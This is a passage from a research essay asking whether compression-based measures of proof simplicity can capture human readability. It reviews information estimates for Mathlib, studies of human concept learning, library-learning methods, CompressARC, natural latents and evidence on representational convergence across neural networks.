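A rough calculation shows how large that contribution might be. Suppose that Mathlib's contributors selected its 463,719 elements from a longer list of candidates that a machine could have produced by itself. The number of bits needed to specify the selection depends on the length of the list.

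| Candidates per element selected | Bits per element | Bits for the whole selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 million |
| 1,000 | 11.4 | 5.3 million |
| 1,000,000 | 21.4 | 9.9 million |

For comparison, if a typical element has 80 tokens and each token takes 19 bits, the library's text comes to about 700 million bits, and the selection would account for 0.1% to 1.4% of it. Lengthening the list from two candidates to a million raises that share only about elevenfold, because the number of bits for the selection grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

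What belongs on the list is uncertain. If it contains every grammatical definition, the number of candidates is enormous, and nearly everything in a definition counts as human choice. If it contains only concepts that any capable mathematician would find useful, human or not, there may be hardly more candidates than elements, and the human share could be close to zero. Some of the selection also reflects the quirks of Lean. The figures therefore show how much human information the selection could contain under each assumption, and the true amount may be much smaller.

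A few million bits is comparable to what a person knows about a language. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) gives rough estimates for an average English-speaking adult with a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms. The total is between 0.8 million and 41 million bits, with a best guess of about 12.5 million. Word meanings account for 12 million bits of the best guess, assuming that a meaning has 300 dimensions at one bit each. Syntax accounts for only about 700 bits. If formal languages are similar, almost all of their information is in the vocabulary, so a grammar that looks neutral is only weak evidence that the whole language is neutral.

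Mollica and Piantadosi also considered a learner who is born with all 40,000 concepts and only has to match them to words. There are 40,000 factorial ways to do this, so specifying the correct one takes about 554,000 bits, or 14 bits per word. The same calculation applies to a machine that has worked out human concepts by itself but has never seen a human language. It would learn very little about how people think from those 14 bits per word, but without them its definitions would use arbitrary labels, and its readers would have to learn a new vocabulary.

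Information about frequency takes less space. In an experiment with 251 participants, Mollica and Piantadosi asked which of two words was more common, and people answered correctly 76.6% of the time. That is roughly the accuracy expected if they distinguished only four levels of frequency, which takes two bits per word. Giving Mathlib's names four different lengths to match how often mathematicians use them would also take two bits per name, adding about 0.9 million bits.

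All of these amounts are small compared with what a reader knows in total. Mollica and Piantadosi cite Thomas Landauer's estimates that human memory has a functional capacity of around a billion bits. The largest figure in the table is about 1% of that.

### Declaring the reader

With a library, the reader remains implicit in the choice of definitions. One could instead specify the reader openly. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the information in a text relative to a stated class of readers, V. Each member of V is a rule that takes a text X and gives probabilities for the answer to some question, Y. Every reader must also have the option of ignoring the text. The uncertainty that remains after reading is

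H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) for any rule f in V,

where f[X](Y) is the probability that f gives to the correct answer after reading X. If H_V(Y) is the same quantity without the text, the usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Suppose Y is the answer to a yes-or-no question about a proof, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If the best readers in V are 90% confident after reading proofs in one style, and are right 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits and the usable information is about 0.53 bits. If they do no better than chance after reading proofs in another style, the usable information is zero, even if those proofs logically determine the answer.

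This measure can distinguish a plain text from an enciphered one, which Kolmogorov complexity barely does. Xu and colleagues give the example of a text encrypted with a publicly known key. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover either version from the other, so both contain the same information in the classical sense. For human readers, the encrypted version has almost no usable information. This difference comes entirely from the limits on the reader, and it disappears if V contains every possible rule, because the measure then reduces to the classical one.

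Rewriting a text can also create usable information, which is impossible in the classical theory. For example, Gómez-Serrano found guidance lacking in the Navier–Stokes manuscript. If a program could work out such guidance from the proof, adding the guidance to the manuscript would add no classical information, but it would add usable information if it helped readers answer questions about the proof.

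Choosing between two particular proofs requires a score for individual texts, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes. The score can be negative. If a proof lowers a reader's probability for the correct answer from 50% to 10%, its usable information is 1 − 3.32 = −2.32 bits.

V is hard to specify. Xu and colleagues present their measure's explicit assumptions as an advantage, but nobody can write down the rules people use to understand proofs. In the encryption example, a class of language-processing programs stands in for the human reader. One could define V by a simple limit, such as the maximum number of earlier results a reader can keep in mind. This would add only a few bits about people, but such a reader would probably be a poor substitute for a mathematician. A more realistic V would need data from actual readers and would therefore contain exactly the information about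 human reasoning that a library can leave out.

### A language model as the code

A language model is a far more detailed model of a reader, or at least of a writer. It assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, and arithmetic coding turns these probabilities into a code. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 leave an interval of width 1/64, which takes about 6 bits to identify. In general, the coded length of a text in bits is about the sum of −log₂ p for its tokens, where p is the probability of each token given those before it. As *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out, training a model to predict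 text is therefore the same as training it to compress text.

The converse needs an extra condition. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) shows that a good compressor yields a comparably good next-token predictor if the compressor has a property called monotonicity. This property is necessary exactly when there exists a certain kind of one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, as cryptographers generally assume, a code can fit human usage well without providing a practical way to predict what a person would write next.

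Bauwens and colleagues suggested language models as a measure of simplicity and described them as using the previous experience of mankind "as an oracle (or condition)". The length of a text under such a model is thus roughly its conditional description length for a reader who has all that experience. A two-part code must also include the model itself, as *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) does. A model such as Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, takes about 1.1 trillion bits at 16 bits per parameter. That is more than 100,000 times the largest estimate for the selection of Mathlib's contents, although many of these bits are presumably redundant or concern the world more than people. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) leaves out the model's length because it becomes negligible when spread over enough text. This is reasonable when comparing compressors,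 but the measured length then excludes what the model has learned from a vast record of human writing.

Unlike a library of definitions, a language model also learns how people reason and make mistakes, since its training text contains both. If many people write that 0.999… is less than 1, the model gives that false statement a fairly short code. A proof checker would reject the statement, but among valid proofs the code would still favour those that resemble what people usually write. It would favour stock phrases such as "it is easy to see that", which are highly predictable and often replace a step that the reader needs.

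## Which basic concepts human readers use

A language model's information about readers comes from a very large body of human writing. Psychologists have tested whether a rule's length in a much smaller language, made of a few logical operations, predicts how hard people find the rule. If length in a language chosen without human data predicted difficulty well, a length criterion could favour readable output without a model of the reader.

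### Learning rules of different lengths

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) studied Boolean concepts, categories defined by combining yes-or-no features. His 215 participants saw drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. For 10 to 20 seconds, a screen showed every possible amoeba, sorted into members and non-members of an invented species. Participants then saw the amoebas one at a time and pressed a button to say whether each belonged.

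Feldman measured a concept's length by counting the literals, or mentions of features, in the shortest formula that expresses it using only "and", "or" and "not". The rule "large and shaded, or large and unshaded" shortens to "large", so its length is 1. The rule "large and shaded, or small and unshaded" has no shorter equivalent, so its length is 4.

Participants' accuracy fell as length rose across 41 types of concept in six families. They also did better when the smaller group of amoebas was the species, an effect that length doesn't explain. Together, the two factors accounted for about half of the variation in performance. Within individual families, length alone accounted for between 37% and 98% of the variation.

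Feldman called his measure "essentially universal" and concluded that difficulty reflects "intrinsic mathematical complexity after all, rather than some idiosyncratic and uniquely human bias". If he is right, a system could predict what people find hard without knowing anything about them. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, considered the result important but asked how far it would extend beyond Boolean concepts. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, later reported that description length also accounted well for how people learn two-dimensional categories, including highly irregular ones.

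### Adding one connective

In the best-known family in Feldman's study, each concept has three features and four members. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had already measured the difficulty of the family's six types of concept in 1961, and Feldman's lengths match the order of difficulty they found. The last column of the table, which is not from his paper, gives the lengths when the language also has "exactly when" as a primitive.

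| Type | Example of a rule | Difficulty for people | Feldman's length | Length with "exactly when" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | large | easiest | 1 | 1 |
| II | large exactly when shaded | second easiest | 4 | 2 |
| III | large if round, shaded if not round | middle | 6 | 4 |
| IV | at least two of large, shaded and round | middle | 6 | 5 |
| V | large exactly when both shaded and round | middle | 6 | 3 |
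| VI | an odd number of large, shaded and round | hardest | 10 | 3 |

With the extra primitive, the rule for type VI becomes "large exactly when (shaded exactly when round)". This rule is shorter than the rules for types III and IV, even though people find type VI the hardest. The two languages can express the same concepts, but only in Feldman's does the order of rule lengths match the order of difficulty for people.

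Even Feldman's language matches human difficulty less closely than it first appears to. Finding the shortest formula is computationally hard, so he used approximate methods, and some of his formulas are longer than necessary. Type III, for example, needs only four literals ("round and large, or not round and shaded"), the same number as type II, which people find easier.

### Inferring people's logical primitives

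*The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) uses this dependence on language to infer which primitives people behave as if they use. Different sets of primitives make different rules short, so they predict different patterns of learning, which can be compared with people's answers.

An online experiment with 1,596 participants used 108 hand-picked concepts. Each participant tried to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. They saw a set of one to five objects that varied in colour, shape and size, and marked which ones were wudsy. The correct answers then stayed on the screen while the participant went on to the next of 25 sets. Overall accuracy was 78%, compared with 56% for guessing.

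Piantadosi and colleagues modelled a learner who starts with a preference for short rules and revises it as examples arrive. Every primitive in a language has a probability, and a rule built from improbable primitives is itself improbable, just as a rare item gets a long codeword. The researchers fitted these probabilities, along with a few parameters for memory and noise, to people's answers on one sequence of examples, then tested the predictions on answers to a different sequence.

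The table gives results for the concepts that need only Boolean logic. NOR ("neither") and NAND ("not both") can each express every Boolean rule alone. A language's score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the new answers, and the second column shows how far that score falls below the best one.

| Primitives | Gap from best score | Variation in individual answers explained | Variation in average difficulty explained |
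|---|---|---|---|
| and, or, not, implies, exactly when | 0 | 88% | 60% |
| and, or, not, exactly when | 8 | 88% | 64% |
| and, or, not | 130 | 87% | 70% |
| NAND | 519 | 84% | 61% |
| NOR | 563 | 85% | 58% |
| Same as first row, but with no preference for short rules | 2,825 | 77% | 6% |

NAND and NOR score worse than the best language, and the difference is statistically reliable. But the data do not reliably separate the best language from "and, or, not". When the researchers repeated the fitting, the order of the top four languages changed. Two of those four, which are not in the table, restrict how rules may combine "and" with "or".

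Including "exactly when" does no harm here, although it ruined the order of Feldman's six types, because this model's probabilities are fitted. Feldman's measure counts every literal equally and ignores the connective, whereas this model can include "exactly when" but give it a low probability, which makes descriptions that use it longer. Specifying a language therefore requires the probabilities of its primitives as well as a list of them, and this study fitted those probabilities to human answers.

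Concepts such as "there is another object of the same shape" need more than Boolean logic. Across all 108 concepts, the best language added "there is", "for all" and "at most one" to Boolean logic. It explained 66% of the variation in individual answers, compared with 59% for the best Boolean language. Adding primitives that range over properties, as in "there is a colour that every object has", worsened the fit in every comparison.

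That last result would be a problem for anyone who wanted to use the fitted language for proofs, because mathematicians constantly make statements about all sets or all functions, and a language tuned to these participants would make such statements long. Piantadosi and colleagues stress that they measured what is natural to learn in their task, not what people can think. A trained mathematician presumably finds different things natural.

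Formal languages may also need extra symbols for things that add no difficulty for people. Logical formulas use variables to keep track of which object is which, and each use adds symbols. In *Learning abstract visual concepts via probabilistic program induction*, Overlan, Piantadosi and Jacobs infer from another learning task that binding a variable adds no complexity to the rules people form. If this holds for readers of mathematics, a symbol count overstates the difficulty of formulas with many variables.

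### Names for the parts of objects

Logical connectives are a small part of any mathematical text, and most of its vocabulary comes from a library. In *Identifying concept libraries from language about object structure*, Wong, McCarthy and colleagues (2022) asked which level of a library best matches the words people choose. They used computer programs to generate 2,000 objects, half line drawings and half block towers, in eight groups such as furniture, vehicles, bridges and castles. Each of 465 participants wrote step-by-step instructions for making ten objects from one group.

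For each group, the researchers wrote four libraries. For nuts and bolts, the smallest had lines and circles, the next added polygons, the third added rings of shapes, and the largest added templates for almost the whole object. The researchers rewrote every program with each library, then used a simple machine-translation model to test how well the parts named in the program predicted the words in people's instructions.

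In most groups, an intermediate-level library predicted people's words best. People tended to mention windows and wheels rather than single lines or entire templates. Their words also depended on the kind of object, so they might call the same circle a knob on a dresser and a wheel on a truck.

The same libraries usually did well on a measure of cost that uses no human data:

cost = number of concepts in the library + average length of a program

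This is encouraging for a length criterion, since it suggests that a search for short descriptions could find the level at which people name things. But the formula adds only the average length of the programs in a group, whereas a two-part code for the whole collection would add the lengths of all 250. The table uses invented numbers to show why this difference matters.

| Library | Concepts | Average program | Concepts plus average program | Concepts plus all 250 programs |
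|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 50 | 60 | 12,510 |
| Medium | 20 | 25 | 45 | 6,270 |
| Large | 35 | 20 | 55 | 5,035 |

The medium library is best if one adds the average program length, and the large library is best if one adds the total. Using the average gives each concept in the library 250 times as much weight relative to the programs. A heavy weight on concepts is plausible because people have limited memories, but choosing it means making an assumption about people.

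The candidate libraries also came from human designers. Wong and colleagues built them from the templates that had generated the objects, and these templates already contained parts such as drawers, roofs and arches. The study therefore shows which level people prefer within a hierarchy of parts that people designed. It did not test whether other people could rebuild the objects from the instructions, a test the researchers recommend.

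### From learning to reading

Unlike a learner, who has to discover a rule, a reader has the text in front of them. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage and colleagues (2019) timed people as they used written explanations to answer questions in two domains, one involving recipes. They varied the length of the explanations, the number of newly defined concepts and the number of repeated terms.

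Among participants who answered correctly, adding new concepts raised the response time by around 20 seconds overall, compared with around 10 seconds for adding length. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant in both domains, the effect of extra lines only in the recipe domain, and the effect of repeated terms in neither. In an earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), the explanations had much less effect on accuracy than on speed.

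Readers were also faster when an explanation embedded a new concept in the line that used it than when it defined the concept explicitly. The earlier version puts the difference at about 15 seconds in one domain and 12 in the other. This is a problem for a criterion that introduces a definition whenever that saves symbols. Such a criterion would name the repeated step in the earlier proof Q, but a reader might still prefer the longer proof without the name.

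The explanations in this study were short, though, so readers had little chance to benefit from a new name. In a long proof that uses a concept a hundred times, learning its name once is probably worth the effort. The result suggests that a definition takes a reader more effort than its length indicates, but it doesn't show how often a concept must recur before defining it saves effort overall.

A familiar name is different because the reader has already learned it. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017), in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, gave 72 professional programmers 15-line pieces of code and asked them to find the mistake in each. Every piece came in three versions, differing only in variable and function names. One version used ordinary words such as "request", another abbreviations such as "rqs", and the third single letters. Comments at the top explained the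 names, so all three versions contained the same information.

| Names | Mistakes in meaning found per minute | Mistakes in syntax found per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.78 | 1.76 |
| Abbreviations | 0.65 | 1.81 |
| Letters | 0.66 | 1.96 |

Programmers found mistakes in meaning about 19% faster when names were full words than when they were either kind of short name. The differences were not statistically significant for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which programmers can find without understanding the code. Hofmeister and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the words' meaning rather than their appearance.

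The three versions have the same logical structure and score the same on a token count. The version with the fewest characters is one that readers found harder. This is a smaller case of the letter cipher, which barely changes Kolmogorov complexity, except that here the effect on readers has been timed.

The penalty for short names may not last. The researchers think programmers may quickly memorise the common abbreviations in a larger program, such as the customary i for a counter. An earlier experiment by Lawrie and others found that abbreviations worked almost as well as words, perhaps because those abbreviations kept more of the original name, as in "isPriNum" for "isPrimeNumber". Mathematicians are used to reading single letters, so full words might help them less than they helped these programmers.

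### How much of the fit comes from people

If description length predicts difficulty only after researchers fit the language to human data, then a criterion that uses that language contains a human model. For the logical connectives, this dependence on human data appears to be weak. Replacing the best set of connectives with NAND lowers the score by 519, less than a fifth of the drop from removing the preference for short rules. NAND also predicts average difficulty about as well as the best language does. A designer could therefore have chosen NAND for its economy, without knowing anything about people, and lost fairly little.

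This comparison makes the unsuitable languages look somewhat better than they are, because Piantadosi and colleagues fitted the weights of the basic concepts in every language to people's answers. Feldman's count is closer to a fair test because he fitted no weights, and it still did reasonably well. But people were already using "and", "or" and "not" to combine ideas before logicians adopted them, so even an unfitted language can partly reflect how people think.

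Such a fit contains little human information. Choosing one of the study's nine sets of connectives takes about three bits. The best language had 27 fitted numbers, or 270 bits if we assume ten bits for each. By comparison, the selection of Mathlib's contents could contain millions of bits. Some of the 27 numbers describe memory and noise, so a designer could keep only the weights of the primitives.

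The features are another matter. All nine languages had the same ready-made words for colour, shape and size, so the experiment could not show what happens when these change. Suppose a language for amoebas replaces "shaded" with "matched", which applies to amoebas that are large and shaded or small and unshaded. The words "large" and "matched" describe every amoeba as completely as "large" and "shaded" do, but the lengths of two rules change places:

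| Rule | Length with "large" and "shaded" | Length with "large" and "matched" |
|---|---|---|
| shaded | 1 | 4 |
| large exactly when shaded | 4 | 1 |

The new language leads to the wrong prediction, because people learn the first rule more easily. Like "grue", "matched" is a usable term but not one of our basic concepts. The experimenters avoided such features by choosing ones that people notice at a glance, which required knowing how people see but did not require statistics.

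On this evidence, choosing the logical connectives for a length criterion probably requires little information about people, but choosing the features and named concepts that the connectives combine requires much more. In a proof, most of those concepts come from the library.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to mathematics, since none of the five studies used a proof. Feldman's longest rule in the table has ten literals and the programs had 15 lines, while OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript has 166 pages. A reader of such a text has to remember earlier results and see why each step is there, which the studies hardly tested. How hard a concept is to learn may not even predict how hard it is to read. "Exactly one element is blue" was among the hardest third of the 108 concepts to learn from examples, but the sentence is easy to understand.

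## Whether compression alone would arrive at human concepts

Using a human vocabulary as the reference language may be harmless if a machine would have invented the same vocabulary anyway. Mathematicians presumably named groups and prime numbers because those concepts recur often. A system that searched for short descriptions might find the same repetition and define the same concepts without using data about people. Its designers could then give it axioms alone instead of Mathlib, and the library it built would contain no model of the reader, even if readers found it familiar.

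### Letting the system write its own library

The search extends the two-part code from one item to a whole collection. Given items x_1 to x_n, such as proofs, the system looks for the library D that minimises

L(D) + L(x_1|D) + L(x_2|D) + … + L(x_n|D).

A practical version would start with an empty library and write every proof in primitives. It would then find a recurring sequence of steps, name it, rewrite the proofs using that name, and keep the name if the total length falls. Repeating this on the rewritten proofs produces definitions that contain earlier definitions. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a machine exploring mathematics by itself could similarly rank its theorems by how much they compress the mathematics it already has.

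People still have to supply the starting primitives, the collection of items, and the weight given to the library relative to the items, even though nothing in the formula refers to people.

The primitives probably matter least when the collection is large, because the system only has to define a missing concept once. A system that starts with "large" and "matched" can define "shaded" after a few uses and then write it as briefly as any other word.

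The weight given to library tokens relative to proof tokens determines how often a step must recur before it gets a name. Defining the earlier 11-token step takes 12 tokens and saves 10 at each use. If library tokens count the same as proof tokens, two uses justify the name. If each library token counts five times, the step needs seven uses, and with a weight of 250, comparable to the one in Wong and colleagues' measure, it needs 301. As the weight rises, the list of named concepts gets shorter and the concepts on it become more general. Nothing in the formula favors a particular weight, though equal weights are the natural default if one cares only about total length.

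The collection has the largest effect. If it consists of theorems that mathematicians chose to prove, it already reflects what they find interesting. If the system generated its own theorems instead, most would be worthless, like the layers of statements joined by "and" in the earlier example. If Aksenov and colleagues are right that human mathematics is the compressible part of formal mathematics, a system might reach it by searching for what compresses well, but the layers of "and" statements are highly compressible too.

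Designers also have to decide how to search, since no program can try every library. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) applies the two-part code to visual puzzles. It has to define the description lengths, the space of possible models and the strategy for searching that space before learning can start.

### A puzzle solver that has seen one puzzle

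A later attempt at the same puzzles comes close to learning without human data. Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, such as moving every object one pixel to the right. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built a small neural network called CompressARC that starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, with the answer removed.

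CompressARC treats a puzzle as a string that a short program should print. The program feeds random noise through a neural network to produce a set of grids. One number, called a seed, selects the noise, and a second seed corrects the output to match every grid the puzzle shows. Training adjusts the network to minimize the estimated length of both seeds. The program can print anything for the missing grid, and what it prints there is its answer. The idea is that a short program must have captured the rule, since a program that only stored the visible grids would be long.

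CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles with about 20 minutes of training per puzzle. This is far below the 87.5% that Liao and Gu cite for a system based on a language model, and later systems have scored higher. But CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and no earlier training, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the competition built around the benchmark, calls its ability to generalise remarkable.

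Much of that ability comes from the design of the network. Liao and Gu explain that a program that prints all the puzzles contains the network's code only once, but needs separate seeds for each puzzle. A more elaborate network can therefore make the whole program shorter if it shortens the seeds. Liao and Gu wrote the network's architecture by hand, and it is part of the library D in the formula above. They designed it to treat all colours alike, and to treat a puzzle the same way when the puzzle is rotated or flipped or its examples are reordered. They added operations for shifting a grid by one pixel and for carrying the largest value so far along a row or column. CompressARC never trained on the benchmark's training puzzles, but Liao and Gu used those puzzles to decide which assumptions to build in.

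A standard network trained on the same single puzzle solved 0.75%. Its training objective also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, but it does show that training on only one puzzle is not enough by itself.

Some of these assumptions are about grids rather than people. A machine that had seen many puzzles could presumably work out, for example, that colours are interchangeable. But people wrote the puzzles, and the rules draw on themes such as objects, goals and counting. CompressARC learned without human examples of solutions, but people chose both its library and its problems.

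### When two learners must share a concept

CompressARC shows only that one system can solve some human puzzles. The case for convergence also needs a reason why different learners would end up with the same concepts, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem that offers one in *Natural Latents*. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, use probabilities to model the same environment. Each explains what they observe with latent variables, which are quantities the agent doesn't observe directly. The theorem gives conditions under which Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

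Suppose that the environment has two observable parts, X_1 and X_2. The theorem assumes that both agents assign the same probabilities to what they will observe there, and that each agent's latent variable satisfies a condition called mediation:

- Mediation: once the agent knows the latent variable, X_1 provides no further information about X_2.

Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent variable also satisfies a second condition:

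- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the latent variable.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk provides almost no information about the state of a distant one.

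The proof starts with redundancy, which means that Alice's variable can be worked out from X_1 alone or from X_2 alone, so it is information that the two parts share. Mediation means that everything they share passes through Bob's variable, so his variable must determine hers. Conversely, Bob could use X_1 or X_2 itself as his latent variable. Alice can be sure that his variable determines hers in both cases only if each part determines hers, which is the redundancy condition. If Bob's variable is natural too, the two variables determine each other.

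The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Wentworth and Lorell take a coin of unknown bias, flip it 1,000 times, and note whether heads or tails came up more often. A second batch of 1,000 flips almost always gives the same majority, so seeing it leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first majority. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

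Natural latents are also relevant to the search for a library, although Wentworth and Lorell don't make this connection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a full description of a chunk of gas takes 100 bits, of which 10 give the temperature. In the last three columns, each library bit counts once, one and a half times, or three times.

| Library | Library bits | Bits for the two chunks | Total at price 1 | Total at price 1.5 | Total at price 3 |
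|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 + 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Temperature | 10 | 90 + 90 | 190 | 195 | 210 |
| The whole first chunk | 100 | 0 + 90 | 190 | 240 | 390 |

With equal weights, the formula gives the temperature and a complete copy of the first chunk the same score. If there are two chunks, a weight on stored information slightly above one favours the temperature, while a weight above two makes storing anything worse than storing nothing. With 1,000 chunks, the temperature scores best at any weight between one and 1,000. When a natural latent exists and shows up in many places, the designers would have to choose a very odd weight to miss it.

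The theorem is the best support for the idea that compression finds our concepts, because it holds for any two agents that meet its conditions, including a person and a machine that has never seen human data. But the agents must already make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts, and many pairs of observables have no natural latent, even an approximate one. Wentworth and Lorell prove that translation is possible when a natural latent exists, but they offer only an intuitive argument that a wide variety of minds will use it.

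The theorem also treats a concept and its renamed versions alike. Suppose Bob lists all possible temperatures in a random order and records only each temperature's position in the list. Under the theorem, his variable is as natural as Alice's thermometer reading, because each determines the other, but Alice would need the whole list to understand him. This is Müller's renaming problem again. The theorem doesn't limit how long the translation is or how hard it is to compute.

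The theorem is also hard to apply to mathematics. It concerns agents who are uncertain about what they will observe, but an ideal reasoner who accepts the axioms is already certain of every theorem that follows from them. Without uncertainty, two parts of mathematics share no information, and the only natural latent is a constant. One could instead draw proofs at random from a collection and ask what two of them have in common, but someone has to choose the collection, and the answer would depend on that choice.

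### Evidence from networks trained on human data

Wentworth and Lorell cite existing AI systems as evidence that concepts converge in practice. One of their sources, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), proposes that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It suggests that one cause is a preference for simple solutions that grows stronger as networks get bigger. If so, ordinary training already performs something like the search for short descriptions.

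The main evidence comes from comparing networks that process images with networks that process text. Huh and colleagues took captioned images from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the images that a vision model places nearest to it and the captions that a language model places nearest to its caption. The alignment score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Better language models scored higher, and among 78 vision models, those that performed well on many tasks were also more like one another. But the highest score between vision and language was 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

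They also prove convergence in an idealised world. There, a network that learns which observations occur together ends up measuring the similarity of two observations a and b by

log [P(a and b) / (P(a) P(b))],

up to a constant. If a and b each occur 10% of the time and occur together 5% of the time, their similarity is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The formula contains only probabilities of events, so a network that sees pictures and one that reads captions would reach the same similarities. The proof requires every picture and every caption to preserve all the information about the event behind it, which real captions don't do.

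Learners can come to share concepts because the subject matter requires them, or because they all learned from the same people. Only the first kind of convergence would help a designer who wants to exclude human data, and these experiments cannot separate the two. The language models learned from human writing. The vision models learned from pictures that people took and selected, in some cases with human labels or captions. In the most suggestive result, Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in a set of small photographs, without any text, and got roughly the arrangement that people perceive. But people had chosen what to photograph, and cameras record colour in three channels designed for human eyes.

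*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge towards the structure that generates their observations. For a language model, much of that structure is human thought, because people wrote the text. Two students who learned from the same textbook will use the same terms, but we can infer little from this about the terms someone who never read it would use.

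Huh and colleagues acknowledge two limits to their argument. Designers often aim to imitate human reasoning, which could push systems towards human-like representations even if others are possible. The argument also applies only to systems that perform well at many tasks. A system with one special purpose, such as a theorem prover restricted to one domain, may find shortcuts that have little to do with a general model of reality.

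### How much the networks actually share

Later tests cast doubt on how much networks converge, even when they are trained on human data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks produce higher scores by chance, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images, recalculated the scores, and counted only the amount by which the original scores exceeded these chance values.

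They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured by comparing all distances between items at once, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by shared neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on how far apart the items are.

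In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that the shared neighbours show much either. The original test used only 1,024 pairs, so a picture's nearest neighbours might not resemble it closely. When they compared one vision model with one language model on larger collections, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. In a large collection, a vision model might match a picture of a car with cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with captions about the same make. The overlap stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours along with the size of the collection. Koepke and colleagues infer that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

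Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strength. For example, stretching all the distances in a network without changing their order leaves every neighbour in place but can lower a score based on distances. They attribute at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found to collection size, because ten neighbours span much shorter distances in a larger collection. They also show that correcting the best match over all layers, as Gröger and colleagues did, can remove a trend that still appears in comparisons of fixed layers. It therefore remains open whether networks converge on distances as well as neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for some convergence as overwhelming, but notes that there is no consensus on what the networks are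 converging towards.

A library of definitions would need to match human concepts in detail as well as in broad category. In algebra, a group is a set with an operation that satisfies certain axioms, and removing the axiom about inverses gives a different concept, the monoid. A machine whose concept was close to ours but not the same could write correct proofs that a reader would misunderstand.

### Compact categories and human categories

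*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of compressed categories with human ones. It uses data from three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. People in those studies also rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

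Shani and colleagues used a standard clustering method to group these words by the lists of numbers that more than 40 language models use to represent them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups matched the human categories at about 0.55 in each model's best layer. Bigger models did not do better. One with 340 million parameters reached 0.60, matching or beating some models a hundred times its size. The models did much worse on typicality. For most of them, the similarity between an item and its category name had a correlation below 0.2 with human typicality ratings.

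The study then scored each way of grouping the words by

cost = complexity + distortion.

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. With eight items, two groups of four have a complexity of 1 bit and four pairs have 2 bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. The machine-made groups had lower combined complexity and distortion than the human categories for every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models tend to form compact statistical summaries, whereas people keep less efficient categories because these support flexible reasoning.

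If so, a system that only minimised description length would move away from human concepts. But the comparison is biased towards the machines' clusters, because it measures distance in the language models' own representations and the clustering method is designed to find groups that are tight by that measure. Human categories would probably score worse even if they were ideal for the way people represent the same items. A fairer test would also measure distance using human judgements of similarity.

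The machine-made groups could still be useful concepts that people lack, but the study gives no evidence of this. A model's compression score did not predict its performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so a grouping can compress well without helping anyone solve problems.

All these models had learned from human text, so they predictably recovered the broad categories. Their failure to capture typicality despite so much exposure to human writing is more informative, because it suggests that a learner without such exposure could differ from us more. The evidence concerns everyday words, though, and mathematical definitions may leave less room for variation.

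### A test without human data

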